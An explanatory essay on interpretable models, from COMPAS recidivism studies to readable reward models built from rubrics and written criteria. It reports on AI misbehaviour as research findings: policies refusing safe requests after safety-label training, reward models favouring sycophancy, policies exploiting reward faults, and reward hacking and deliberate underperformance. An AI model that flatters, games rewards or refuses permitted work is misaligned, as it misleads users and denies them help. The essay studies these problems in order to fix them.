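In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people they had recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences, and predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. They averaged 62%, close to COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also trained a logistic regression on seven features, which was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. One with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

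equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-feature model on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. A model with two features and thousands of training records has little room to overfit, so this is a weak explanation for the tie. The company has a better point in asking for a test on data from elsewhere.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained little except the most predictive facts, and participants got immediate feedback on 50 cases in a row, which judges never do. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets, varying the feedback, the amount of information and the share of people who reoffended. On the original data, they got nearly the same result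 as Dressel and Farid.

| Study | COMPAS | Readable model | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.0% | 66.5% (three rules) | – |
| Dressel and Farid | 65.4% | 66.6% (seven features) | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues | 65% | 68% (five features) | 64% |

People did much worse on the other datasets. In one, only 11% of the Broward defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right about this outcome 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. The algorithms' 89% accuracy is not impressive, though, because a rule that predicted no violent arrests would have scored the same.

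Comparing rankings avoids this problem. In data on 1,954 people from a southwestern state, 9% went back to prison. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten extra facts about each person, on topics such as employment and drinking. When these participants got no feedback, the half of the group they judged riskiest contained 58% of the people who went back, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, a checklist already in use, and 80% for a logistic regression.

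Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. Even if the results hold, they support using algorithms over unaided human judgement, but not opaque models over readable ones, since logistic regression, a readable model, gave the best ranking. They do weaken the idea that age and prior offences are enough, because the regression ranked people better with the ten extra facts. A list of three rules would have had to ignore most of those facts.

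### Does a readable model work in another place?

A model that answers only yes or no is of little use when few people reoffend, because "no" is nearly always the best guess. Readable models can give probabilities instead. Rudin shows a score that estimates the chance of arrest within three years of release, made with the same RiskSLIM program as the seizure score. It adds one point each for having at least two prior arrests, having at least five, having any arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. The risk is σ(points − 1), so a 22-year-old with six prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has three points and a risk of 88%.

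Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*, trained interpretable models on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several matched opaque models at predicting recidivism and did better than COMPAS or the Arnold PSA, a pretrial score that is itself a simple table. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 systematic review, likewise found that logistic regression and random forests performed similarly.

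The researchers also examined whether a model works outside the place where it was developed. They concluded that models might be more accurate if developers trained them separately for each location and kept them up to date. Rudin and colleagues point out that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States, so a score that was right about young people twenty years ago may be wrong today. A readable score goes out of date as fast as a secret one, but outsiders can see which assumptions to check. Agencies can also apply a score to the wrong decision, as Broward County did when it used the COMPAS score designed for parole to decide on pretrial release.

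### Did COMPAS depend on race?

ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a logistic regression that predicted whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. The inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant later reoffended. With the other inputs held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get one of these scores.

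This regression is a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS, and its weight on race need not correspond to anything in the formula. Suppose a score depends only on age, and gives 3 points to people aged 25 to 34 and 1 point to people aged 35 to 45. If 60% of one racial group and 40% of another are in the younger bracket, and the rest are in the older one, the average scores will be 2.2 and 1.8. A regression that treats ages 25 to 45 as a single category will attribute the difference of 0.4 to race.

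Something like this may have happened with COMPAS. ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, with everyone from 25 to 45 in the middle one. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming that the score changes with age in a straight line, which is not quite what the regression does, but the bands cause a similar problem. They estimate that the raw score falls by about 0.74 between the ages of 26 and 44, yet the regression treats those two ages as the same.

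Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each raw COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The typical error of their best method was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race. This analysis is also post hoc, however, and has gaps. Including race slightly improved the predictions with every method they tried, and most of the remainder stayed unexplained. They also had no data on any of the 22 questions about education, work and substance use, one of which asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Answers to such questions could carry information about race into the score even if the formula doesn't include race.

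ProPublica and its critics could study only the scores that defendants had already received. If they could have changed one answer on a form and rerun COMPAS, they could have settled much of the dispute. Developers can run this kind of test on a reward model. But if they only fit a regression to its past scores, they could make the same mistake as ProPublica, for example by concluding that the model rewards citations when it actually rewards length.

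ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on its regression or on what the COMPAS formula contains. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. ProPublica also published its data and code, which allowed Rudin and colleagues to find fault with its regression.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. The defence rests on a different comparison. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a given rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both comparisons are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them:

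false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If, in both groups, 61% of the people a tool rated higher risk were arrested again, and the tool had rated 63% of those arrested again as higher risk, its false positive rates would still be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is about three quarters of the one ProPublica found. In *The COMPAS case* (2025), Rodà uses a similar example to argue that unequal false positive rates do not prove discrimination. Rodà also finds that only 52% of women with higher scores were arrested again, compared with 65% of men, a difference that got far less attention.

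### Equal accuracy at predicting arrests

The arithmetic shifts the dispute to p, which measures arrests. ProPublica counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them again within two years. But innocent people can be arrested, and many people who commit crimes never are. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one and 50% in the other. The recorded recidivism rates will be 30% and 20%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, and testing it against arrest records won't reveal the problem. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that much of the research on fair algorithms neglects such problems with the underlying crime data.

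This is label bias, as in the pneumonia data, but it is harder to correct. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could tell which way the label was wrong. Nobody has a complete record of crimes to compare with the arrests. The inputs have the same weakness, because data on prior offences also come from police and court records. A reader of the CORELS list can see that it relies on these records, but can't tell from the list how misleading they are.

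The Broward data also have more ordinary faults. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found that nearly 4% matched a score with the wrong criminal record. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. In the data as published, 45% of people were arrested again, so predicting no arrest for anyone would be right 55% of the time. With the mistake corrected, that rule would be right more often, which makes 66% accuracy look even less impressive.

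The readable model and COMPAS have equally low accuracy, possibly because the outcome is too noisy for any model to predict well. Rudin proposes banning opaque models that have an equally good readable alternative. COMPAS would fall under that ban, since its secret formula offers no benefit to justify the secrecy. But equal accuracy does not show that either model is good enough to help decide who goes to jail.

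Although the participants in Dressel and Farid's experiment and COMPAS had nearly the same accuracy, they agreed about only 69.2% of defendants, according to Dartmouth. For the other 308 of every 1,000 defendants, one prediction was right and the other wrong, so the prediction they received would depend on which method the court used.

Some researchers now use convictions instead of arrests as the label. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) describes models that predict a new conviction within three years. Its researchers chose this outcome to avoid biases common in arrest data. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions are a better measure, but did not have complete conviction records for Broward County. A conviction requires stronger evidence than an arrest, but it still usually begins with one, so courts will tend to record more convictions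 where police make more arrests.

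## When does interpretability cost accuracy?

A list of three readable rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, but replacing part of a mammogram network with a simpler comparison made its predictions worse. Both results are consistent with statistical theory, because restricting a model's form can reduce errors from overfitting but increase errors from patterns the model can no longer represent.

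### Two sources of error

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats a demand for interpretability as a restriction on training. Training normally searches a large class of models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Requiring interpretability limits the search to the models in that class that people can understand. The analysis works for any definition of "interpretable" that the developer chooses without looking at the training data.

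A trained model's error rate on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because the program learns from limited data and may fit chance patterns in it. Restricting the class never lowers the approximation error, and raises it if the restriction excludes the best model. But it tends to lower the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

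In a made-up example, the best flexible model gets about 15% of cases wrong and the best interpretable one about 18%. With 500 training examples, the estimation error is 8 percentage points for the flexible class and 2 for the interpretable one. Both estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, a typical rate.

| Training examples | Flexible class | Interpretable class |
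|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 + 8 = 23% | 18 + 2 = 20% |
| 2,000 | 15 + 4 = 19% | 18 + 1 = 19% |
| 50,000 | 15 + 0.8 = 15.8% | 18 + 0.2 = 18.2% |

Restricting the model to an interpretable class improves accuracy when there is little data, makes no difference with 2,000 examples, and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points with 50,000. If the best interpretable model had the same 15% error rate as the best flexible one, the flexible class would have no advantage at any dataset size. Researchers who report a tradeoff and those who report none may therefore both be right about their own data. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existence of the tradeoff as contentious.

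Learning theory limits how large the estimation error can be. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The remaining quantity, d, is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The limit describes the worst case, and a particular trained model may do much better. The number of weights in a reward model is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will overfit.

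Clean labels can strengthen the case for a flexible class. If the class contains a model that makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). Ignoring constants, d = 100 and m = 10,000 would give an estimation error of 0.01 instead of 0.1. An interpretable class without such a model would have a higher approximation error, and its estimation error might also shrink more slowly, even though the class is smaller.

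Requiring interpretability can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that joins three conditions with "or", where each condition joins several yes-or-no features with "and". People can read such a rule easily, but no program can reliably find a good one in reasonable time unless a whole family of hard problems has fast randomised solutions. If some rule of this kind fits the data perfectly, a program can quickly find an equivalent rule in a different form. With 20 features, however, it has to choose among 64,000 small conditions, and the result may be too long to read. In this case, requiring the readable form excludes the rules a program could find quickly, even though it excludes no good predictions.

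Developers can measure on their own data how much accuracy they lose by using a simpler model. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose finding the lowest loss available at each level of simplicity. One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to a common unit. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with an average squared error of 0.25. From their figures, the best formula using height alone would have an error of about 0.42, so dropping weight adds about 0.17. The shorter formula is also easier to explain, since in the longer one extra weight lowers the predicted age, even though heavier children tend to be older.

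### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument for interpretable models relies on the Rashomon set, the models that come close to the best accuracy. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, it is

{f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε}

where f* is the model in F with the lowest training loss. If the loss is the error rate, f* is wrong 20% of the time and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

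Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. If a share r of all models is good, the chance that at least one of k simple models is good is approximately

1 − (1 − r)^k

With 500 simple models and a ratio of 1%, the chance is 99.3%. If the ratio is 0.1%, it falls to 39%.

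Real ratios are far smaller than this. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for decision trees seven levels deep, and even the ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. Simple models are also not a random sample, so the calculation illustrates the idea but does not give realistic odds. A more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the loss changes only gradually between neighbouring models. If both hold, a large enough Rashomon set must contain several simple models. Developers can rarely check these conditions.

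The researchers also looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to random forests, and compared the results with the estimated Rashomon ratio. On the datasets with large ratios, the five methods performed within about 5 percentage points of one another, and each did about equally well on training data and new data. The researchers therefore suggest an easy test, which is to run several standard methods and, if they perform similarly, search for an interpretable model.

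The test is useful but not conclusive, since the methods also tied on some datasets with small ratios. A 5-point difference would matter a great deal to a lender. The data were tables, so the result gives little evidence about whether simple models of text can compete.

### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Labels about people are often noisy because the outcome depends partly on luck or someone recorded it wrongly. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the measured loss more variable, so results on the training data predict results on new data less well. The analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models to reduce it. A larger share of the models in that class is good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a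 2024 restatement of the argument, adds that simplifying helps even if a complex process produced the data, because the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

The experiments support this account. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, testing on held-out data led them to choose shallower decision trees. In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average.

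Part of this growth has a less welcome cause. If a model's error rate is e on correct labels, and noise reverses a random share ρ of the labels, its measured error rate becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

If a complex model is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one 16%, reversing a quarter of the labels raises their measured error rates to 30% and 33%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3, so a tolerance of 5 points now admits the simple model to the set, even though its error rate on correct labels is still 6 points higher. Noise does give simple models a real advantage, because complex models are more likely to overfit to it, but it also makes some of the simple models' mistakes harder to detect.

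Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Many of their results also rely on a loss that scores each prediction only as right or wrong. They do not yet know how far the results extend to losses that depend on the size of a mistake, like the one developers use to train reward models.

### Comparisons across many datasets

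In tests on tabular data, interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. In 2011 Ulf Johansson and colleagues compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but often only by a small margin. Rossberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, then kept the five most understandable of the ten most predictive features. The resulting models remained accurate.

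In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested whether people understood simple models better than opaque ones on two public policy problems. Opaque models with explanations could be as understandable as supposedly interpretable ones, and extra information sometimes confused people. A developer who gives up accuracy for a simpler model may therefore gain less understanding than expected.

The strongest opaque models for tables now include foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial datasets. One of them, TabICL, takes in a whole training table together with a new case and predicts the new case's label without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced its last stage with a weighted average:

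prediction = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … + w_n y_n

Each y_i is the label of a past case, and the weight w_i is larger when that case resembles the new one in the network's internal representation. A doctor could look up the past patients who contributed most to a prediction. The researchers tested several versions on 55 datasets.

| Version of TabICL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, averaging 32 predictions | 83.33% |
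| Original, single prediction | 83.05% |
| Retrained with an opaque last stage | 82.91% |
| Retrained with a weighted average | 82.87% |
| Average of the five most similar cases | 81.28% |

The fairest comparison is between the two retrained versions with full last stages, where the readable one scored only 0.04 points lower. But its weights were spread about as widely as an equal average over 29% of the past cases, which would be 2,900 cases per prediction if there were 10,000. Limiting the average to five cases makes it practical to check but lowers the score by about 1.6 points.

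Even then, only the last stage is readable. A doctor can see which past patients the network treated as similar, but not how it calculated similarity. Much of the accuracy comes from that hidden calculation. Finding similar cases by their original features and averaging a comparable number of them was about 5 points less accurate.

### The cost of a readable language model

Rudin and colleagues cite image networks that became more interpretable without losing accuracy, so interpretability doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on data that isn't in a table. But for language models, the most direct attempt to make the network itself readable has involved a major tradeoff.

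In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each unit then has only a few connections, so people have a better chance of tracing what it does.

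The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without making the model perform too badly. The remaining units and their connections, called a circuit, show how the model does the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit had only 12 units and 9 connections. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each.

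The researchers predicted one model's failure by reading its circuit. The model decided how to close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Developers would want to find this kind of weakness in a reward model before a policy learns to exploit it.

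But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They found that making a model larger without adding non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

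*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could individually explain a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes a tradeoff between capability and interpretability that larger models can ease.

### What carries over to reward models

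Reward models differ from risk scores in their labels, their inputs and what happens after training.

A reward model learns from judgements on which people often disagree, rather than from recorded outcomes such as loan repayment. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. Anthropic reported in the same year that its researchers agreed with its contractors about 63% of the time.

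Disagreement between people limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choice. Suppose two people agree on 73% of comparisons and all comparisons are equally difficult. Each person must then pick the more popular response 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, and no model can predict their choices more accurately than that. If people instead agree completely on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73%.

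This much noise should favour simple reward models, but it also makes their loss of accuracy look smaller. If 16% of the test labels are randomly reversed, a readable model that is 5 points less accurate than an opaque one will appear only 3.4 points less accurate. Disagreement between people is also partly systematic. If most annotators prefer confident answers, both simple and complex models can learn that preference, and collecting more labels will not remove it.

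Reward models score free text, which lacks ready-made features such as a patient's age, so complex models have an advantage. Developers can make only the last stage readable, which reduced accuracy very little in the TabICL experiment, though that experiment used tables. Or they can try to make the whole network readable, as Gao and colleagues did, but this takes much more computation. Part of that extra computation would be repeated throughout the policy's training, because the reward model has to score every response the policy produces.

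The results on estimation error and Rashomon sets assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, but policy training changes which responses are common. If training fully maximised the reward minus the KL penalty, the share of each kind of response would be

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's responses contain a flattering phrase, and the reward model wrongly scores them 2 points above all other responses. With β = 0.2, training would multiply their share relative to the others by e^10, or about 22,000, and they would make up 96% of the policy's output. But only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs in a test set would include one, so the fault could lower test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Real training usually stops before this extreme, but it shifts the policy in the same direction.

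Test accuracy therefore gives developers little reason to choose one reward model in a large Rashomon set over another, even though the models may score unusual responses very differently. If some of the models are readable, developers can reject those with an obvious fault, such as a score that keeps rising with response length, but only when the fault is in a part of the model they can read.

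## Can a reward be computed from written criteria?

Free text has no ready-made inputs for a readable reward model, so a developer who wants one has to create them. One approach is to write criteria for a good response and have a judge rate each response on each criterion. A short formula then combines the ratings into a reward.

### From rated qualities to yes-or-no rules

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built an early version. They asked a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as factuality, readability and level of detail, and added the response's length as a fourteenth feature. They then fitted 14 weights to preference data using

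P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ_1(a_1 − b_1) + … + λ_14(a_14 − b_14))

where a_i and b_i are the two responses' scores on feature i and λ_i is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses. A different language model then compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. When Flan-T5, a small open model, supplied the ratings, the picks won 74% of the comparisons. Picks from an ordinary reward model trained from the same Flan-T5 won 59%.

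This is weaker evidence for splitting quality into parts than it seems. When Flan-T5 rated only helpfulness, the picks still won 71%, so most of the advantage came from asking a language model for a rating instead of training it on a small preference dataset. An ordinary reward model other developers had trained on much more data won 83%.

The weights were also hard to interpret. When GPT-3.5, a stronger model, supplied the ratings, helpfulness had the largest weight (0.246) and readability had 0.184. With Flan-T5 and the same preference data, helpfulness fell to 0.037 and readability to −0.120, so a more readable response got a lower reward if its other ratings were the same. Most of the ratings rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. The weights are therefore a poor guide to what the annotators valued, even though they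 describe the reward correctly.

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced broad ratings with yes-or-no propositions, because they had observed that language models judge narrow questions more accurately. They wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing safe ones. Typical propositions were that the response contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user's request. The reward was

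total reward = R + w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + … + w_nφ_n

where R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, and φ_i is the probability, according to the judge, that proposition i is true. The researchers wrote rules for ranking responses. For an unsafe request, for instance, a polite refusal should beat a judgmental one, and both should beat a response with the forbidden content. They generated examples of each type and chose weights that put the better response ahead by at least 1 wherever possible. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

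They compared the resulting policy with one trained on helpfulness alone and one whose reward model had also learned from human safety labels. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Training reward | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one average, and the written rules score best on it. A developer who considers an unsafe response much worse than a needless refusal might still prefer the human labels.

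The human labels had at first caused a larger problem, making the first policy trained on them refuse every safe request in the test. The annotators had ranked many good refusals of unsafe requests, but the data contained too few examples of bad refusals of safe ones, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this only after training the policy, and had to fix the data and retrain. With written rules, a developer can penalise refusals of safe requests directly.

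However, the total reward was only partly readable, because it included the opaque helpfulness score. Mu and colleagues also expected their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where the rules are less obvious.

### A weighted checklist for each prompt

Later researchers based the whole reward on written criteria. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on that question's reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending a safe dose over the first four hours and 4 for explaining why doctors should correct the acidity only partially at first.

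A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric. Prohibitions fit the same formula if c_j is 1 when the response avoids the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write them with negative weights, but the calculation is equivalent.

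Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a prohibition with a weight of 4. A response meets the first two criteria, misses the third and violates the prohibition. Its reward is (5 + 3) / 14 = 0.57. Without the violation, it would be (5 + 3 + 4) / 14 = 0.86.

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a violation by meeting other criteria. A response that meets all three criteria but violates the prohibition gets 10/14 = 0.71, more than the 9/14 = 0.64 for one that respects the prohibition but meets only the first criterion. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the prohibition a weight above 10, the total of the other three, or apply it as a separate veto. An empty response would also get 4/14 = 0.29 for respecting the prohibition. Anyone can find these problems from the formula before training begins.

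Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gives after reading the whole rubric. People can still read the criteria behind a single rating, but they can't see how the judge combined them. The single rating produced the best policies overall. The researchers describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret and control, but harder to tune and sometimes brittle.

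Their most detailed results therefore show the value of giving the judge written criteria, not of the readable sum. They trained policies on about 3,500 medical prompts and scored them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by physicians. Policies scored 23.9% when the judge gave a rating without a rubric, 31.7% when it also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when it saw a rubric generated from that answer. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well (34.8%). Removing the labels showing each criterion's importance didn't hurt the policies, but keeping only the essential criteria did.

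A rubric can also omit something important. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital's name gives this response full marks. The paper's program looks for such gaps by having one language model write bad responses that satisfy every criterion, while another revises the rubric to catch them. The program's rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt.

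Rubrics are useful even for problems with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Turning Claude's constitution into a reward

The most ambitious attempt to build a general reward from written criteria is *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026). Gaebler and colleagues started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave. They had a Claude model turn it into 329 rubric items, about 60% of which concern being helpful or avoiding harm. Each item quotes the constitution, defines a behaviour and describes what each score means. On an item about clever arguments for breaking an absolute rule, a response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers (for example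 by suggesting "just this once") and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

The researchers wanted each item to measure a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. An item for political balance failed this test, because a response that argued both sides well and one that argued neither could get the same score. They replaced it with separate items for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. They also left out behaviours that nobody can judge from a single response, such as deliberate underperformance.

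A judge can't reliably detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from one response, because praise for a poem, for example, may be sincere. The judge therefore rewrites the prompt without the user's opinion, gets a new response from the same model and compares the two responses. If the model rates the poem 5 out of 5 for a user who loves it and 3 for a user who gives no opinion, the original response gets a high sycophancy score. The judge tests for discrimination in a similar way, by removing details such as the person's gender.

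Many of the 329 items hardly ever applied to the prompts in the experiments. The researchers kept 89, mainly those whose scores varied enough to distinguish responses. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate responses on these items and separately ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution. To produce a ranking, the model picked the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

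The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores. To fit the weights, the researchers used the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. At each step,

P(response y is picked) = e^(r_y) / (sum of e^r over the responses that remain)

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being picked first. The second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the probability of this exact ranking is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded rankings as probable as possible.

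Gaebler and colleagues compared the rubric rewards with five neural reward models published by other developers. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen ranked responses much as the neural models did. When the researchers required desirable behaviours to have non-negative weights and undesirable ones non-positive weights, the rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. For GPT-OSS, they were only 0.37 to 0.50. Agreement was also lower on the other types of prompt.

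These correlations show that the rubric rewards are plausible, but they don't measure how much accuracy a readable formula loses. The researchers point out that neural reward models can reward bad behaviour, so closer agreement with them is not always better. The prompts with the highest agreement may also have been the easiest, because each came with deliberately different responses, including an outright refusal and a more harmful answer.

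### What happens when developers change the weights?

With a readable reward, developers can change one priority without collecting new preference data. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. At a setting of 1, a response whose conservative argument scored two points higher than its liberal one gained one standard deviation of reward. For each of 1,000 political questions, they selected the candidate response with the highest reward, then trained the model to imitate those responses.

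The trained models became more conservative as the weight increased, including on seven topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen could reach or exceed both ends of the political range the researchers found among existing AI models.

In another experiment, the researchers raised the weight on helpfulness and trained on requests where more helpful answers tended to be less safe. The models became more helpful and more harmful. The weight let developers choose a point on this tradeoff but did not remove it.

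The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weight made some of the most conservative models more liberal. General knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored below the originals.

A model trained on conservative answers would be expected to become more conservative. It is more informative that the change carried over to new topics and had few side effects. But the method gave the models little opportunity to exploit the reward, because the researchers used it only to choose among a fixed pool of responses prepared for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave open what would happen in that case.

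They also scored each response once and reused the scores for every choice of weights. Reinforcement learning would require new scores throughout training. That would take far more computation than running an ordinary reward model once per response, because 86 of the 89 items are graded separately and the other three require a comparison with a fresh response.

### Can a rubric correct biased preference data?

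Preference data suffer from label bias when people or AI judges systematically prefer something that the developers don't want. Mu and colleagues found that when users were at risk of self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Earlier research cited by Gaebler and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match their own views, so training on their preferences can encourage sycophancy.

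As with the asthma patients, accuracy tests won't expose this bias, and the worse model can score higher on them. A reward model that detects agreement will predict these people's choices better than one that doesn't, but it will also reward flattery more.

A rubric can expose this kind of fault. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings included a positive weight on sycophancy, even though Gemma was given the full constitution, which discourages sycophancy, when it ranked the responses. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because many of the 89 scores overlap, the positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma prefers sycophancy. But it does mean that a more sycophantic response got a higher reward when all other scores were equal, which a developer can see and correct.

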